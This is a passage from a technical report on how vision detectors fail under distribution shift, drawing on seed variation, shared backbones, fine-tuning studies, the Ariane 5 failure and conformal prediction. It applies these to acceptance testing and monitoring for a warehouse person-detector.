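The accuracy of the copies trained from scratch varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. On the pixelated photographs, a copy two standard deviations above the average would score about 25%, and a copy two standard deviations below it would score about 15%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs correlated only weakly with its accuracy on degraded ones. Copies that started from a shared checkpoint varied less under pixelation but more under altered contrast.

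Blur lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by about 35 points on average, while copies trained with different seeds typically differed by less than one point, so none of the 30 would have handled blur well. The copies differed more in their individual answers. On photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, two fine-tuned copies disagreed on 25% of the images, compared with 9% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

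D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect with an unfamiliar camera. They fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting point. The training images came from four types of camera, and the team also tested the copies on a fifth. The copies' AUCs varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287, against 3,712) did not fully explain the difference. Two copies whose scores corresponded to almost the same disease rates on the four familiar cameras differed markedly on the fifth. A clinic using only the familiar cameras could have swapped one copy for the other without noticing. If it then bought the fifth type, the two copies would have needed different thresholds.

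### When familiar accuracy does predict shifted accuracy

There is strong counterevidence in *Accuracy on the Line*, the source of the earlier camera-trap figures, which evaluated more than 3,000 trained models on familiar data and on shifted data. In many cases the two accuracies lay close to a straight line after a rescaling that stretched the ends of the range. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

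| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | A newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images up to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy still fell under the shift, but by a predictable amount, and the models that did best on familiar data generally did best on shifted data too. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data usually changed both accuracies but preserved the linear relationship between them. Other researchers found similar linear relationships for object detection. The ordinary test score is therefore useful to a buyer choosing between a weak detector and a strong one.

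These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. The models on the line ranged from old, simple methods to modern networks, so their accuracies differed widely. The 50 copies all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so they sat at about the same point along the line and differed only in how far they fell from it.

For some shifts the scatter is large. *Accuracy on the Line* also tested tumour-detection models on tissue slides from a new hospital that used different staining and imaging. Among models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Pretraining did not make the result more predictable, and varying the training images reduced the scatter without removing it. One possible cause is that many slides look alike. When the researchers filled a test set of small photographs with altered versions of a few originals,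 the scatter grew substantially, as expected when the effective sample is small.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on shifted data. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the best score on familiar data will miss the best model for the new site.

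Average accuracy on shifted images can rise in a straight line with accuracy on familiar images even when the relation reverses for some groups of shifted images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then searched for large subsets of those images on which models with higher accuracy on familiar images did worse. They chose the subsets with one set of models and measured the correlations with another to guard against coincidence.

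| Shifted data | Correlation on all images | Correlation on the subset | Size of the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 of 71,433 |
| Camera-trap images from another location | 0.89 | −0.77 | Up to 1,000 of 6,122 |

77% of the X-rays can show the opposite of the overall trend because a large gain on the rest can outweigh a small loss on those images. If a stronger model loses two points of accuracy on the 77% and gains 15 on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about two points.

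Salaudeen and colleagues searched for negative correlations, so the sizes of these subsets are weak evidence of how often such a group of images would occur by chance at a site. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so general difficulty does not explain the reversals. The results also held, though less strongly, when the researchers chose the subsets and measured the correlations using models with different architectures. In one dataset of photographs and drawings, they found a clear reversal on only 6% of the images.

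It is hard to tell what the images in a subset have in common. The camera-trap subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Automatic descriptions of the subset mentioned frost, glare and motion blur, but Salaudeen and colleagues found such descriptions unreliable. Picking the images least like the training images did not find the reversals.

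Models that match images to text and were not trained further on these datasets showed no reversal on the same subsets, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this as proof of robustness, because the models' pretraining data may have included these images, or may differ from the "familiar" images as much as from the shifted ones.

Methods that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they failed when groups differed in a misleading association, such as one between an object and its background, but worked much better on groups defined only by the kind of object.

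### Estimating what has not yet appeared

An evaluator cannot list the scenes that a test lacks, but can estimate how common they are. Suppose a reviewer draws 200 clips at random from different days and sorts them by type, such as "one person walking in daylight" or "two people carrying a ladder". If 12 of the clips are the only one of their type, the Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next clip will be of a new type:

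$$P(\text{new type})\approx\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{clips}}=\frac{12}{200}=6\%$$

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed the rule at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). One way to understand it is to remove each clip in turn and check whether its type occurs among the other 199. For 12 clips it does not, so in 6% of these trials the removed clip would have been a new type.

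The estimate covers all unseen types together. About six of the next 100 clips should show something absent from the first 200, but the estimate doesn't show what those things will be or whether the detector will cope with them. It is also uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a worst-case average squared error of about $0.61/n$, which means a typical error of 5.5 percentage points for 200 clips. That worst case involves many more than 12 one-off types, so the error here is probably smaller.

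If every type had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but some types could still be missing. By the rule of three, a particular type absent from 200 clips could still make up 1.5% of all clips. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can reliably estimate the unseen share in relative terms for every possible distribution.

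The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewer sorts the clips. With only two types, "person" and "no person", there would probably be no one-off types. If every combination of clothing, pose and light were a separate type, nearly every clip would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. The reviewer should therefore choose the types before looking at the clips, based on conditions likely to affect the detector. If speed is not one of those conditions, a clip of a runner counts as another person in daylight, and the sorting does not reveal runners as a separate group.

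The rule assumes independent clips, but pieces of continuous video are far from independent. Suppose the reviewer cuts each of the 200 clips into ten pieces and counts them as 2,000 clips. Every type now appears at least ten times, so the estimate falls from 6% to zero although the footage is the same. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) prove in *Just Wing It* that the problem can persist however long the recording is. In their example, there are far more types than observations, and each observation usually repeats the previous one. Unseen types have at least three quarters of the probability, but if the observation changes only 1% of the time, the Good-Turing estimate averages at most 1%.

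Their remedy is to ignore neighbouring observations when checking whether a type has occurred before. At the warehouse, a reviewer could compare each clip only with clips from other days, so that ten clips of one unusual event no longer count as repeats of each other. The gap between compared clips has to be long enough that the later scene is nearly independent of the earlier one. A day may be enough for the people in the aisle, but the seasons would need a gap of months, which leaves almost nothing to compare in a six-month recording. The method also assumes that the mix of scenes stays the same over time, so it doesn't account for a new recorder.

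## What sites that share a checkpoint have in common

One site's recordings will always lack some scenes, but other sites that run the same checkpoint may have recorded them. A supplier who hears from all these sites could learn of a weakness long before most of them encounter it. However, sharing a checkpoint also spreads any weakness in its weights to every site that copies the file. The 1996 loss of the Ariane 5 rocket shows how a component with a good record can carry a weakness from one user to the next.

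### The loss of Ariane 5

Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996 and broke up within 40 seconds of the command to ignite its main engine. Its engineers had reused the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and motion, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a function that aligned the rocket's inertial reference unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. It served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

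The function calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and stored it as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach that limit during the 40 seconds. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the value passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. A backup unit with identical software shut down first, as its specification required after any such error, and the active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer steered by the diagnostic data the active unit was now sending, and the rocket swung round and broke apart.

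More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed this weakness, since none of them could have triggered it. The backup protected against a random hardware fault in one unit, but it was useless here because both units had the same flaw and received the same motion. Similarly, a second warehouse camera with the same checkpoint helps if a pallet blocks the first, but if a runner is badly blurred in both views, both copies of the detector will probably miss the runner.

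The documents that the engineers exchanged also left out the limit. The unit's specification did not list the restrictions on its use, and the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements. So nobody tested the unit on that trajectory, although engineers could have done so on the ground with simulated signals. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised such tests. It also promised that equipment makers would tell the rocket's designers how their units behave normally and when they fail, and that the designers would tell the makers how they intend to use the units.

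A detector's limits are harder to document than those of the Ariane software. Its engineers reviewed their code and found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed it had a large safety margin. A detector's supplier has to test it on images to find the highest speed at which it can detect a person, because no line of code sets that limit.

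### Similar backbones, similar losses

Detectors that are not copies of each other can also share a weakness if they use the same kind of backbone. *Robust Onion*, published in June 2026, tested this with six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a user names in text. It degraded test images with pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again; turbulence, which imitates the shimmer of hot air; and motion blur. The table gives mAP on COCO, in percent, before and after pixelation.

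| Detector | Backbone | Original images | Pixelated images | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| MM-GDINO-T | Swin-T | 50.4 | 29.2 | 58% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 34.2 | 67% |
| MM-GDINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71% |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.3 | 42.2 | 70% |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet | 53.7 | 26.9 | 50% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 | 61.7 | 51.8 | 84% |
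| YOLO-World-L | Convolutional | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22% |

The three detectors with a Swin-L backbone come from different research projects, yet they kept nearly the same share of their scores. The three GLEE detectors have the same design except for the backbone, and they kept between 50% and 84% of their scores. Across all three kinds of degradation, detectors with similar backbones lost accuracy to a similar degree, with three exceptions among 23.

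The backbone only partly explains how much of its score a detector keeps on degraded images. GLEE-Plus kept 70% of its score under pixelation, while an earlier training stage with the same Swin-L backbone kept 82%. Larger detectors also kept more of their scores than small ones, with correlations of 0.68 for pixelation, 0.78 for turbulence and 0.77 for motion blur. The amount of pretraining data correlated less strongly, at 0.35 to 0.42.

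The researchers compared the features of degraded and original images at several depths of the backbone to find where the damage arises. The features differed most in the early layers and overlapped more in the later ones. Backbones of similar depth showed a similar pattern, which may be why the detectors built on them fail in similar ways. Adding words about low resolution to the text prompt made almost no difference, so a site probably can't compensate for poor images by mentioning their quality in the prompt.

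The choice of benchmark can hide such a weakness from every buyer at once. On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets, the detectors kept about 60% of their scores under strong pixelation, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. About half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO, and about 10% of ODinW-13 objects are very small, compared with 42% in COCO. Large, isolated objects are still relatively easy to detect when pixelated. A supplier who quotes only the ODinW-13 result therefore overstates how well the detector would work on a warehouse camera that has to find distant people in a busy aisle.

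Some sites buy detectors from two suppliers so that one can catch what the other misses. These results are a reason for those sites to ask which backbones the detectors use, because two products with different names and training data may still miss the same runner if they share a backbone.

### What a better backbone gives every user

Because of the backbone's influence, one improvement to it can also help many users. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a backbone with seven billion weights on a huge collection of unlabelled images, then froze it and trained a small detector of 100 million weights on its features. They scored the detector with a strict form of mAP that averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

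On COCO the new system scored 65.6, barely ahead of a rival at 65.3 whose makers had trained about two billion weights. On COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of distribution shift, it scored 66.4 and the rival 64.0. The backbone's advantage was therefore much clearer on shifted images than on ordinary ones, although the two systems also differ in their detectors. (The score on COCO-O is higher than on COCO, but the two sets contain different images, so this does not mean that the shift made detection easier.)

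Any site can build on this backbone without paying to train one. Siméoni and colleagues also point out that a single pass through a frozen backbone can supply features for several tasks. A warehouse could use one set of features to detect people, spot smoke and inspect forks. But if a new recorder erased detail that those features depend on, all three functions could get worse at the same time, even if different teams had built them. A good average over six kinds of shift does not rule this out, because the new recorder may cause a kind of shift that was not among the six.

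### Measuring whether models fail together

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenization for the tendency of several systems to fail the same individuals. Their main example is a job applicant whom every employer rejects because the employers use similar screening software. They measure it by comparing how often all the systems fail the same individual with how often that would happen if their failures were unrelated:

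$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ models fail on the same case})}{\Pr(\text{model 1 fails})\times\cdots\times\Pr(\text{model } k\text{ fails})}$$

If two detectors each miss 5% of people and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same person 0.25% of the time, and $H$ is 1. If the detectors are identical and receive the same images, both miss the same 5%, so $H$ is 0.05/0.0025 = 20. $H$ measures the tendency to fail together separately from each model's accuracy, so it can be high even when every model is good on average.

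Different sites film different people, so Bommasani and colleagues also define a version for groups. It can be applied to the warehouse figures used earlier, in which one frame in 1,000 shows a runner and the detector misses 90% of runners and 2% of walkers. Suppose two sites have these rates, and their misses are independent within each group. Then

$$H=\frac{0.001\times0.90^2+0.999\times0.02^2}{0.0209^2}\approx2.8$$

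With three such sites, $H$ is about 81. Runners are rare, but they account for almost all the cases where three sites fail on the same kind of scene.

Sharing training data usually made models fail together more often. Bommasani and colleagues trained models for different tasks, such as predicting a person's income and employment, either on the same people's records or on separate records from the same source. The models trained on the same records generally had a higher $H$ but almost the same error rates as the others, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

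The results for shared pretrained models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to tell from photographs of celebrities whether each person wore earrings or a necklace. The team trained some models from scratch, fully fine-tuned others from CLIP, and trained only a final layer on CLIP's features for the rest. They expected the models trained from scratch to fail together least, since those models shared no pretrained weights. Instead, those models failed together most, followed by the ones with only a new final layer, and then the fully fine-tuned ones.

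Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the models trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training protected the others from this. In the text experiments, which included no models trained from scratch, training a new final layer gave the highest $H$. A method that left 99.92% of the pretrained weights unchanged gave about the same $H$ as full fine-tuning, so the share of weights that models have in common is a poor guide to how often they fail together. Sites that run one checkpoint unchanged, with the same settings, will still make the same errors on the same images.

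*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a theoretical account of when it helps to train separate models. A shared failure may come from random choices in training, in which case retraining with a new seed can produce a model that succeeds where the first failed. It may also occur because the training data lacks the case entirely, and then new seeds help little.

For the second source, suppose a condition appears in a fraction $p$ of images. A training set of $N$ independent images lacks it with probability $(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$. If the condition appears in one image in 10,000 and three companies each collect 10,000 images, each company has a 37% chance of lacking it. The chance that all three lack it is 5%, the same as if they had pooled their 30,000 images.

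| | Chance that a given company lacks the condition | Chance that all three lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | 37% | 5% |
| Pooled data | 5% | 5% |

In this example, pooling greatly reduces each company's own risk but doesn't change the risk of a gap they all share. The example favors pooling, since a detector may need far more than one image to learn a condition. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can remove this kind of gap in the worst case. The amount of data has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the required safety. Here, reducing the 37% to 1% would take about 46,000 images.

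### Fine-tuned copies

Many sites fine-tune the checkpoint they receive, so they no longer share all its strengths and weaknesses. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a pretrained classifier. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, while linear probing changes only the final layer, which turns features into answers. Across ten test pairs, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85% vs. 83%) but less accurate on shifted data (59% vs. 66%).

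They explain the loss with a simple model that computes features $Bx$ from an input $x$ and multiplies them by a final layer $v$. With squared error, the gradient that changes the features is

$$\nabla_B L=-2\sum_i\left(y_i-v^{\top}Bx_i\right)v\,x_i^{\top}$$

Every term contains a training input $x_i$, so training changes $B$ only in directions that occur in the training data. The final layer adapts to the changed features, but it must also process the unchanged ones.

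As a small example of the effect, suppose the right answer is $x_1+x_2$, where $x_2$ is zero for walkers and varies only for runners. The pretrained feature is $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, so it already equals the right answer. The final layer multiplies this feature by $v$, which starts at zero, and the site's training images show only walkers.

- Linear probing raises $v$ to 1. The output is $x_1+x_2$, which is right for everyone.
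- Full fine-tuning, in very small steps, changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. It ends with $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$, while $b_2$ remains 1. The output is $x_1+0.79x_2$.

Both models are perfect on walkers, so testing them on the site's own images shows no difference, but the fully fine-tuned one underestimates the part of the answer that concerns runners by 21%. Kumar and colleagues propose training the final layer first and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, the first step leaves no error on the training images, so the second changes nothing. In their experiments, this order was more accurate than full fine-tuning alone, by one percentage point on familiar data and ten on shifted data. Full fine-tuning still beat linear probing when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

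Changing only the final layer can also lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. Training a final layer raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 85.4% but lowered average accuracy on the shifted versions from 73.3% to 71.8%. They also found that small changes in fine-tuning settings could greatly alter accuracy under shift, and that accuracy on the fine-tuning task did not reveal the best settings.

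Their remedy is to average the original weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$, one by one:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Averaging the original and fine-tuned models works because the second started from the first. Averaging two neural networks normally produces a useless one. With $\alpha=0.5$, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned one by 6.2 percentage points at new camera-trap locations, and by 9.0 and 23.2 points on two tests of small changes between video frames. On the data used for fine-tuning, it lost at most 0.3 points. A site can try this only if it kept the original checkpoint.

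*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025), a more recent comparison of seven fine-tuning methods on one pretrained network, reached a different conclusion. To study distribution shift, the researchers trained on one style of image, such as photographs or clip art, and tested on the others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose and levelled off along with ordinary accuracy, with no sign of a trade-off. Full fine-tuning did best, at 73%, and linear probing worst, at 61%.

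The different pretraining may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used a network trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, while the two earlier studies used networks trained with captions or on unlabelled images. Li and colleagues also compared the methods at the point in training where each did best on the shifted images, and a site without such images could not identify that point. Together, the three studies do not show that full fine-tuning is generally harmful or generally harmless.

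All three studies used classifiers, but *Robust Onion* reports a large loss in a detector. Fine-tuning GLIP-T on driving images raised its score on such images from 31.4 to 66.4 but cut its score on COCO from 46.6 to 3.0. Part of that drop may be because the driving images lack many COCO classes. On a separate set of driving images in bad weather, the overall score rose from 33.8 to 36.0, but the score in rain fell from 40.5 to 36.4. Freezing the original weights and training about 2.4 million new ones beside them instead gave scores of 55.2 on the driving images and 33.4 on COCO.

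Fine-tuning can also help. RegionCLIP, one of the other detectors, kept 35% of its COCO score under pixelation before fine-tuning on ordinary COCO images and 55% afterwards. A supplier's test of the original checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of how a fine-tuned copy will perform. Sites that started from the same checkpoint may need to know how each has changed it before they can learn from each other's failures.

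### Pooling the experience of many sites

The best argument for sharing a checkpoint is that many sites together encounter rare conditions much sooner than one site does. Suppose a condition occurs at random at each site, independently of the other sites, once every ten years on average. The probability that at least one of $N$ sites encounters it within a year is $1-e^{-N/10}$.

| Sites | Chance that at least one meets it within a year | Average wait for the first occurrence |
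|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 years |
| 5 | 39% | 2 years |
| 20 | 86% | 6 months |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 5 weeks |

If 20 sites share a checkpoint, 19 of them could usually learn from another site about a condition that makes it fail. A failure at one site would be weaker evidence about the others if their detectors had been developed separately, and each organisation might then have to find its own detector's weaknesses.

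This advantage disappears if staff don't notice or report failures. A miss often leaves no trace, and a site may prefer not to publicise one. If staff notice and report one failure in 20, the 20 sites together have a 10% chance of producing a warning within a year, the same as a single site where staff notice and report every failure.

The calculation also assumes that the sites meet the condition at different times. If a camera maker sends new firmware to every site on the same night, results from one site can't give the others advance warning. The mammography machines in Aberdeen received their software upgrade on different dates, so a jump in the AI's recall rate at the first machine could have served as a warning for the rest.

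A pooled record without failures is weaker evidence than pooled reports of failures. At one site, 180 clean days put the upper limit on the daily failure rate at 1 in 60. At 20 sites, 3,600 clean site-days lower the limit to 1 in 1,200, but only for the average across sites. One site could fail on one day in 60 while the other 19 never failed, and the average would still be 1 in 1,200. The pooled record therefore lowers the limit for a particular site only if there is reason to think that the site resembles the others. Accuracy varied widely among the 546 cameras in StreamTrap, although they all used the same model. Under conservative Bayesian inference, a record from elsewhere counts for little without good evidence that the new site is no harder.

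The relevance of a reported failure depends less on how closely the sites resemble each other. If one warehouse sends the supplier a clip in which the detector missed a runner, the supplier can run the same weights on the clip and see the failure. Operators of other sites with those weights then know their own detectors have the same weakness, even if they cannot tell how often runners will appear there.

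### Documentation and new versions

A site can use a warning or a corrected checkpoint only if it knows which model it runs and what has changed. Studies of open-source software suggest that this information is often missing. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compares changes to pretrained models with changes to ordinary software libraries, across 4,988 releases of 323 projects that use pretrained models.

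| | Pretrained models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that changed at least one | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Changes that developers documented | 37.9% | 66.7% |
| Documented changes that included a reason | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals, as a share of all changes | 8.3% | 23.1% |

Projects tended to add models and leave the old ones in place. Developers documented 75% of model replacements but only 17% of removals. Version updates made up 39% of library changes, but the study has no such category for models, and it reports that model makers number their versions inconsistently. Projects may have good reasons to keep old models, so the low rate of change does not prove neglect. Still, only 11 of the 328 model changes that developers explained were responses to an update of the model or of software it depended on.

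Developers also struggle to get information from the people who made a model. For *From Release to Adoption*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) read 840 reports of problems with pretrained models in 31 projects. Poor output was the most common specific complaint. In other reports, people described missing model files or inaccurate instructions, or asked for the original training settings. Without those settings, a developer who finds that a detector misses runners may not be able to tell whether the training images included any.

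Problems with models took an average of 40 days to resolve, compared with 26 for other problems, although the statistical evidence for that difference is modest. Problems with a model's performance or output averaged 79 days, and those that involved training or evaluation averaged 202. If 19 other sites each meet a condition once in ten years on average, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will meet it within 79 days. The supplier should therefore warn the other sites as soon as it confirms a failure, without waiting for a corrected checkpoint.

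The warning would need to identify the exact weights, the threshold and the way the software prepares each frame, because a site with different settings may not have the same problem. It should also describe the condition in terms a site can check, such as the length of the blur in pixels or the recorder's compression level. The Ariane unit's specification left out the equivalent restrictions on its use.

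A corrected checkpoint can introduce new failures. Its weights may give walkers different scores, so the old threshold may no longer suit them, and months of service with the old weights do not show how well the new ones will work. If all the sites install the checkpoint on the same day, any new weakness will reach them all at once. Installing it at a few sites first gives the others a chance to hear of a problem before they switch.

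## Tests before acceptance and monitoring in service

If a supplier installs a new checkpoint at a few sites first, the checkpoint's weaknesses show up there in live use. An acceptance test, which a system has to pass before a site relies on it, can reveal many of them earlier. A random sample of the warehouse's footage would mostly show people walking, so it is better to list the conditions to test and then find footage of each.

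### An acceptance test for the warehouse

The safety manager first lists the conditions that can occur in the aisle. Some will be in incident and near-miss reports, and forklift drivers, cleaners and night staff can add others. The equipment manuals describe more, such as a night mode or a lower bitrate when the network is busy. Each entry needs a measurable quantity, because "fast motion" could mean a jog at noon with 12 pixels of blur or a sprint at night with 40. The manager should rank the entries by how much harm a missed detection could cause, because ranking them by frequency would put runners near the bottom.

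Staff can collect footage of common conditions but have to stage the rare ones. They close the aisle, park the forklifts and ask volunteers of different heights, in different clothes, to run across in both directions by day and by night. The test uses the installed cameras with their normal settings. A crossing counts as detected only if the stop signal reaches the forklifts in time, since detecting a person in a single frame may not trigger the signal. Staged runs are only an approximation, because volunteers may not move like people escaping a falling load. Any condition the site can't stage stays on the list as untested.

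A technician can then reuse each staged crossing to test every video format. The technician saves the camera's video at the highest quality available and passes it through each codec, bitrate, resolution and brightness scale that the recorder offers. The recorder itself is the best tool for this, because two H.265 encoders can discard different details. Archived footage is a poor starting point, since re-encoding compresses it a second time and cannot restore detail that the old recorder discarded. Testing different camera settings, such as exposure and noise reduction, requires new recordings.

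Because all the versions show the same crossings, even a small test can reveal a difference between formats. Suppose the detector finds six people in the old format that it misses in the new one, and finds no one in the new format that it misses in the old. If the formats were equally good, the probability of a result this one-sided would be $2\times(1/2)^6$, or about 3%.

The site also has to decide how many crossings to test in each condition. If the detector misses no one in about 60 crossings, the rule of three lets the site claim with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of people in that condition. However, a test that permits no misses rejects many good detectors. The table shows how many crossings are needed to support the same claim when the site permits a few misses.

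| Misses permitted | Crossings needed | Chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

At one crossing a minute, 153 crossings take about two and a half hours. The manager must choose a row before the test starts. If the detector misses someone in the first 59 crossings and the manager then adds 34 more, the detector gets two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The figures also assume that crossings are independent, so 153 runs by three volunteers are weaker evidence than 153 runs by many people.

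Even a good detector may fail at least one condition when many are tested. With 153 crossings for each of ten conditions, a detector that misses 1% of people in every condition has only about a 49% chance of passing all ten. After a failure, the site can fix the problem or run a larger test with new crossings. Repeating the same test until the detector passes would prove little.

The report should give the results for each condition and format separately. With up to three misses permitted, an invented set of results might look like this:

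| Condition | Crossings | Missed, old recorder | Missed, new recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, daylight | 153 | 0 | 2 |
| Walking, night | 153 | 2 | 11 |
| Running, daylight | 153 | 128 | 137 |
| Running, night | 153 | 149 | 152 |
| Thick smoke | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |

With these results, the site could accept the detector for walkers with the old recorder, but not for night shifts with the new recorder or for runners with either one. The site might lower the threshold, ask the supplier for a better checkpoint, or put up a gate that makes people stop before they cross. If it changes the threshold or the checkpoint, it needs to test the detector again on new crossings.

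### What synthetic corruption can show

When staging is too dangerous or expensive, developers often use software to add blur, noise or fog to existing images. This is cheap, the labels stay valid, and the developer controls the severity exactly. A tester can lengthen the simulated blur by five pixels at a time until the detector fails, which gives a rough operating limit. If the detector fails at 15 pixels and the warehouse camera produces 40 pixels of blur at night, the site has good reason to stage real runners.

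A pass is less informative than a failure, because it depends on how closely the software imitates the real process. Re-encoding video with the site's own recorder uses the real process, but simulated motion blur often smears the whole frame evenly, while a real runner's arms blur more than the body. Simulated stain changes also failed to predict DinoBloom's poor results with another microscope.

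A method can even help on synthetic images and do harm on real ones. Evidence for this comes from conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of possible labels that should include the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The user takes some labelled images and computes a score for each:

$$s(x,y)=1-p(y\mid x)$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the right label $y$. The user finds the value $q$ that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. For a new image, the set contains every label with a score of at most $q$. Sandireddy's rule for alarm thresholds uses the same idea to limit misses. The set includes the right label about 90% of the time if the labelled images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new site or recorder can break that condition.

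Correia and Louizos (2025) measured what happens then in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, using iWildCam's camera-trap images and ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption to ordinary photographs at five levels of severity. For each test they had 300 labelled images from the old distribution and 300 unlabelled ones from the new. The table gives coverage, the share of images whose prediction set contained the right label, for which the target was 90%.

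| Method | Camera traps | Mildest corruption | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% | 78.7% | 29.8% |
| Estimated importance weights | 80.3% | 84.0% | 48.2% |
| Larger sets when the model is uncertain | 95.2% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| A separate threshold for each image | 67.7% | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Optimal transport | 88.2% | 94.8% | 84.0% |

A method by Gibbs and colleagues that sets a separate threshold for each image raised coverage by 55 percentage points under the most severe corruption but lowered it by 12 at the camera traps. A developer who tested only on synthetic images would have expected it to help there. Correia and Louizos suggest that the great imbalance between species, or a kind of shift the method was not designed for, may have hurt its performance. The datasets differ in many ways besides being synthetic or real, so the comparison doesn't isolate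 the cause. Without correction, coverage at the camera traps was close to coverage under the mildest corruption, but nobody could have known beforehand which severity would match.

Their own method uses optimal transport. Nobody knows the right labels of the new images, but the model scores every possible label. The method builds one distribution of scores as if the model's probabilities were correct and another as if the labels were random. It then weights the old images to reduce an upper bound on the coverage error, on the assumption that the true scores lie between the two distributions. That assumption held in most of their tests but is not guaranteed.

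The sets grew little as they failed more often. Without correction, the average set contained 2.7 labels under the mildest corruption and 3.3 under the most severe, while the share of sets that lacked the right label rose from 21% to 70%. Restoring coverage to about 90% under the most severe corruption required sets averaging 339 of the 1,000 labels, too many to be useful. When class frequencies changed along with the most severe corruption, the method that enlarges sets for uncertain images reached only 31.2% coverage, down from 86.1%.

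### Comparing new footage with old

A site can also monitor the detector after accepting it. Common monitors differ in what they would reveal about the two warehouse failures.

| Monitor | New recorder | One person running for 1.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Daily statistics of the images | Probably visible | Lost in the average |
| Out-of-distribution score for each short clip | Probably visible | Visible if the score responds to movement |
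| Average confidence | Visible if scores fall | Lost in the average |
| Audit of randomly chosen clips | Visible if misses are common enough | Rarely in the sample |
| Log of equipment changes | Visible at once | Not recorded |

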